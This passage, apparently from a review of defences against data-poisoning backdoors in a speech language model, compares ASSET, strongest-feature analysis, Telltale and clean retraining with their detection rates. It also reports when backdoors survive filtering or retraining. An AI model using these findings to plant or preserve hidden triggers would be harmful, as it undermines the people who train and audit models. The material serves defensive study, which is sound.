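| ASSET | Poison differs from a trusted sample of clean data | 1,000 unlabelled samples in most tests | About one extra training run |
| Strongest feature | No equally common feature affects the output as much as the trigger | None | 100,000 trained models per experiment |
| Telltale | Losses on poisoned samples behave differently once the model has converged | None | One long training run and a small extra network |
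| Clean retraining | Components trained on clean data will not respond to the trigger | A clean, labelled training set | Retraining most of the model |

Fortier and colleagues worked with a multitask model. The other three groups did not test their methods on a model trained for several labelled tasks at once.

### Comparing suspect data with trusted data

ASSET trains a separate detector network in two alternating steps. One step lowers a loss on the trusted samples, and the other raises a loss on the suspect ones. Clean suspect samples resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. The trusted set contains nothing like the poison, so the poison's loss keeps rising.

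The first step uses the variance of the detector's output scores. With *k* scores *f*₁ to *f*ₖ and average *f̄*, this is

(1/*k*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)².

ASSET's first step reduces the spread of the detector's scores across classes, making them equal so that the detector favours no class. The second step increases that spread on unlabelled data, or the ordinary classification loss on labelled data. To set a cut-off, ASSET fits a bell curve to the half of the samples with the lowest losses and flags any sample too far outside it. The defender doesn't need to know the poisoning rate, but it must be below one half.

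Pan and colleagues point out that a perfect detector exists whenever clean data never contain the trigger, but they do not show that their procedure will find it, which they leave to future work.

The basic version fails when poison is rare. It removed 39.0% of the poison and 37.3% of the clean images when 5% of CIFAR-10 carried a patch trigger. Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner step that trains a small network to distinguish trusted samples from suspect ones, using the outputs of a model trained on the poisoned data. Only the samples this network most confidently identifies as suspect go on to the loss-raising step. This increased the share of poison removed to 99.5%.

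The inner step still depends on how the poisoned model represents the data, but it doesn't need the poison to be the main source of variation. Suppose the small network is trained on equal numbers of trusted and suspect recordings from the worked example and learns the difference perfectly. Its score for a recording is *s*/(*s* + *b*), where *s* and *b* are how common such recordings are in the suspect and trusted sets. With 7.5% poison, every clean recording scores 0.925/1.925, or about 0.48, whether the speaker is a man or a woman, while a poisoned recording scores almost 1. The difference between men and women misled both 2018 filters, but here it appears in both sets and cancels out. Even if men made up 60% of the trusted set and half of the suspect set, clean women would score just 0.54.

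Pan and colleagues tested ASSET in three kinds of training on CIFAR-10. The table shows average elimination rates.

| Training | Attacks | ASSET | SPECTRE | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, from scratch | 7 | 95.8% | 68.2% | 48.9% |
| Self-supervised, with SimCLR | 3 | 95.0% | 1.1% | 17.8% |
| Transfer learning | 4 | 97.2% | 70.4% | 30.3% |

ASSET's average sacrifice rate was at most 1.5% in each setting, and its elimination rate never fell below 90%. In the supervised tests, the largest difference between ASSET and the other methods was on Narcissus, a clean-label attack that poisons only 25 images. ASSET removed 92.0% of them, while none of the seven other methods removed more than 12.0%.

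The self-supervised comparison is less fair. The other filters had no labels, so they had to examine all the images together instead of one class at a time. Two of the three attacks also had success rates below 20% even before filtering.

In transfer learning, a network already trained on other data is trained further on the suspect data. Pan and colleagues found that, with the same triggers and poisoning rate, poisoned and clean images overlapped more in such a network than in one trained from scratch. The speech encoder also started from a pretrained model, so some of the overlap there could come from pretraining rather than multitask training.

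The trusted set has to match the suspect data closely. When Pan and colleagues used traffic signs as the trusted set for CIFAR-10, ASSET flagged every clean image and none of the poison. For speech, a microphone or accent missing from the trusted set could look just like a trigger. Size matters less, since ten trusted images were enough to remove 98.2% of the patch-trigger poison.

A few poisoned samples in the trusted set can also make ASSET fail. When 10 of the 1,000 trusted samples were poisoned, it found only 0.16% of the poison. A perfect inner network would still have given poisoned samples a score of about 0.83 by the calculation above, because they made up 5% of the suspect set and 1% of the trusted set. The failure was therefore probably caused by the other step, which repeatedly lowers the detector's loss on the triggered samples in the trusted set.

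Gao and colleagues, who propose a competing method, found that ASSET flagged 37% of the images in CIFAR-10 when none were poisoned. Against a source-specific backdoor, it removed 73.4% of the poisoned images and 37.5% of the clean ones. The false alarms on the unpoisoned dataset may come from ASSET's inner step, which selects the most suspicious samples even when none are poisoned.

### The trigger as the strongest feature

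Khaddaj and colleagues showed with their hat experiment that a trigger can look just like a natural feature, so every defence needs an assumption about what distinguishes the two. Some natural features work as triggers without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data.

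Here a feature is anything that a sample either has or lacks. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on samples with the feature when the training data contain *k* other samples with it. The output is the margin by which the model prefers the sample's given label. The feature's strength at *k* is

*g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of adding one more such sample. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of samples, with strength measured when a fixed share of those samples, usually half, is in the training data.

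A working backdoor must be strong at some amount of poison, because the model rarely gives triggered inputs the attacker's label without poison and usually does with all of it. But the defender may measure the strength at an amount where adding poison changes little. In one attack that poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, half of the poison was enough to teach the trigger fully, so adding more had almost no effect. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean samples with an AUROC of only 60.9%. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 99.3%.

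Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each training sample raised or lowered the output on every other sample. Poisoned samples raise one another's outputs because each helps teach the trigger. The method searches for groups whose members raise one another's outputs most strongly, compared with the effect of samples outside the group. An exact search is impractical, so it runs many approximate searches and deletes the 10% of samples that appear most often in the resulting groups. The poisoned samples still have to form a group, but the group is defined by their effects on outputs rather than by distance in an embedding.

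The method worked against all eight attacks tested. In the 5% case, it deleted 20% of the samples. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. In the first attack, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while activation clustering left it at 19.7%. Filtering reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

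A feature can dominate an embedding without having much effect on the output being attacked. The speaker's sex dominated the speech embedding, but it wouldn't compete with the trigger under this definition, which compares only features that occur equally often. About half of the recordings have female speakers, while only about 6% of the emotion recordings are poisoned.

A particular sentence is a closer rival to the click, since it might occur in 8% or more of the recordings. One sentence dominated a cluster in the speech test, but the actors read the same sentences in all six emotions, so one more recording of "It's eleven o'clock" should teach the model little about which other recordings of that sentence sound angry. The click, by contrast, hardly moved a clean model's embeddings, but after poisoning it usually made the model answer "angry". The assumption could therefore hold for the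 emotion attack, though no one has measured it.

It is less certain for transcription, where the words are the output. Recordings that contain a rare name may strongly help the model transcribe that name elsewhere, just as a few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve accuracy on that breed (Khaddaj and colleagues' example of a strong feature). Deleting such recordings would remove useful data. A defender who didn't know which task was under attack could measure all four outputs with the same trained models, but would then have four lists of suspect recordings to judge.

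The computation is the main obstacle. If a speech model took one hour to train, training 100,000 of them one after another would take more than eleven years.

### Tracking losses during training

Telltale is based on the idea that a poisoned model learns two different tasks, one from the clean samples and one from the trigger, so Gao and colleagues expected the losses on clean and poisoned samples to change differently during training. Simple rules about these losses don't work for every attack, because poisoned samples had lower losses than clean ones with an ordinary patch trigger but higher losses with the Narcissus attack.

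The defender trains the model as usual and continues after the validation loss stops improving. Telltale keeps only the losses from this later period, for example the 93rd to the 120th pass through the data. A small network compresses each sample's sequence of losses, and a Fourier transform, which normally divides a signal into frequencies, describes the result by amplitude and phase. A density-based method then clusters the samples.

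Telltale therefore still needs poisoned samples to form a cluster, but in the loss histories. Its clustering method doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance and can find just one in clean data. When Gao and colleagues used k-means with two clusters instead, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

The Fourier step improves detection, but it isn't entirely clear why. Without it, Telltale removed 83.3% of the poisoned images in a patch attack and 40.1% of the clean images. The full method removed 99.9% and 0.17%. A Fourier transform alone keeps the relative distances between points the same, so the gain must come from using amplitude and phase. The transform also acts on compressed numbers whose order may not correspond to time, so the results don't show that Telltale detects differences in how quickly losses fluctuate.

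Gao and colleagues tested more kinds of data than the other studies discussed here.

| Data and task | Trigger | Elimination rate | Sacrifice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Narcissus | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10 images | Patch for one source class | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| Spoken commands | Cough | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | Random noise | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | Misspelled word | 99.42% | 0.17% |
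| Faces, predicting age | White square | 100% | 0.04% |

On CIFAR-10 without poison, it flagged 1.24% of the images. Against an attack that Qi and colleagues designed to evade embedding filters, it removed 95.3% of the poison and 1.97% of the clean images. (The abstract says that Telltale always removed at least 95.52% of the poison and at most 0.61% of the clean samples, but several of these results fall outside those limits.)

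The age test most closely resembles one of the speech attacks, because the model predicts a number and the attacker chooses one false age. Telltale doesn't need a target class, so a defender wouldn't have to guess which ages to group together. In a multitask model, the defender could also record the loss for each task separately. The emotion attack falsifies only the emotion label, so the poison should mainly affect the emotion loss. The speaker's sex would matter only if it made emotions easier or harder to learn.

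Telltale could wrongly flag clean recordings in which the emotion is unclear. In two image tests, it wrongly flagged 217 clean images, and the model misclassified 128 of them. The speech model misclassified about 36% of clean emotion recordings in testing. If it also keeps misclassifying many clean training recordings, their losses could resemble those of poisoned ones.

### Retraining parts of the model

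Many defences repair the model instead of filtering the data. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed work on an already trained model. Fortier and colleagues showed what happens when a user keeps one poisoned component and trains the rest on clean data, although they were not trying to build a defence. They also tested the reverse, in which some components never learn from poisoned data.

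| Training | Attack success: transcription | Attack success: emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All components trained on poisoned data | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Clean encoder kept, the rest trained on poisoned data | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Only the encoder trained on poisoned data | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Only the connector trained on poisoned data | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Only the language model's adapters trained on poisoned data | 0.0% | 57.1% |
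| Poisoned encoder kept, the rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Poisoned connector kept, the rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Poisoned adapters kept, the rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 17.2% |

A clean encoder doesn't protect the model if the later components learn from poisoned data. The trigger barely shifts a clean encoder's embeddings, but by training on the attacker's labels, the later components still learn to detect the trigger.

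Retraining on clean data removed the transcription backdoor whichever component the user kept. For emotion, attack success after retraining was 63.5% when the user kept the poisoned encoder and below 20% when they kept either of the other components. The lower figures may be ordinary errors, since random guessing among six emotions would give "angry" about 17% of the time. Retraining also defeated the attacks on sex and age when the user kept the poisoned encoder.

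Fortier and colleagues also passed clean and triggered versions of the same recordings through the connector after it had been trained on clean data. The outputs for the two versions were almost identical for transcription, sex and age. For emotion, their cosine similarity was 0.93, so the connector had reduced the trigger's effect without removing it.

They hypothesise that emotion labels are more ambiguous than transcripts. A recording has one correct transcript, which the attacker's sentence plainly contradicts, but a frightened voice might also pass for an angry one. Clean training may therefore leave both labels plausible and allow the backdoor to survive.

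The transcription result is weak evidence for this explanation. The attack counts as successful only if the model outputs the attacker's exact sentence, and the retrained components had never learned to output it. The attack on the speaker's sex is a better comparison, because "female" is a normal answer that the components learned from clean data. That backdoor still disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts for a label that is rarely ambiguous. However, the sex and emotion models also used different recordings and learned different sets of tasks.

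Clean retraining could help someone who has downloaded a suspect encoder and has their own clean, labelled recordings. Someone whose own training data may be poisoned would need to filter it first. These tests may understate the danger even for a downloaded encoder, because the tested encoder had learned the backdoor together with a poisoned connector and language model. When Fortier and colleagues trained only the encoder on poisoned data and kept the later components clean and fixed, the transcription attack succeeded 95.9% of the time. They didn't test whether an encoder poisoned this way would keep its backdoor after a user retrained the later components.
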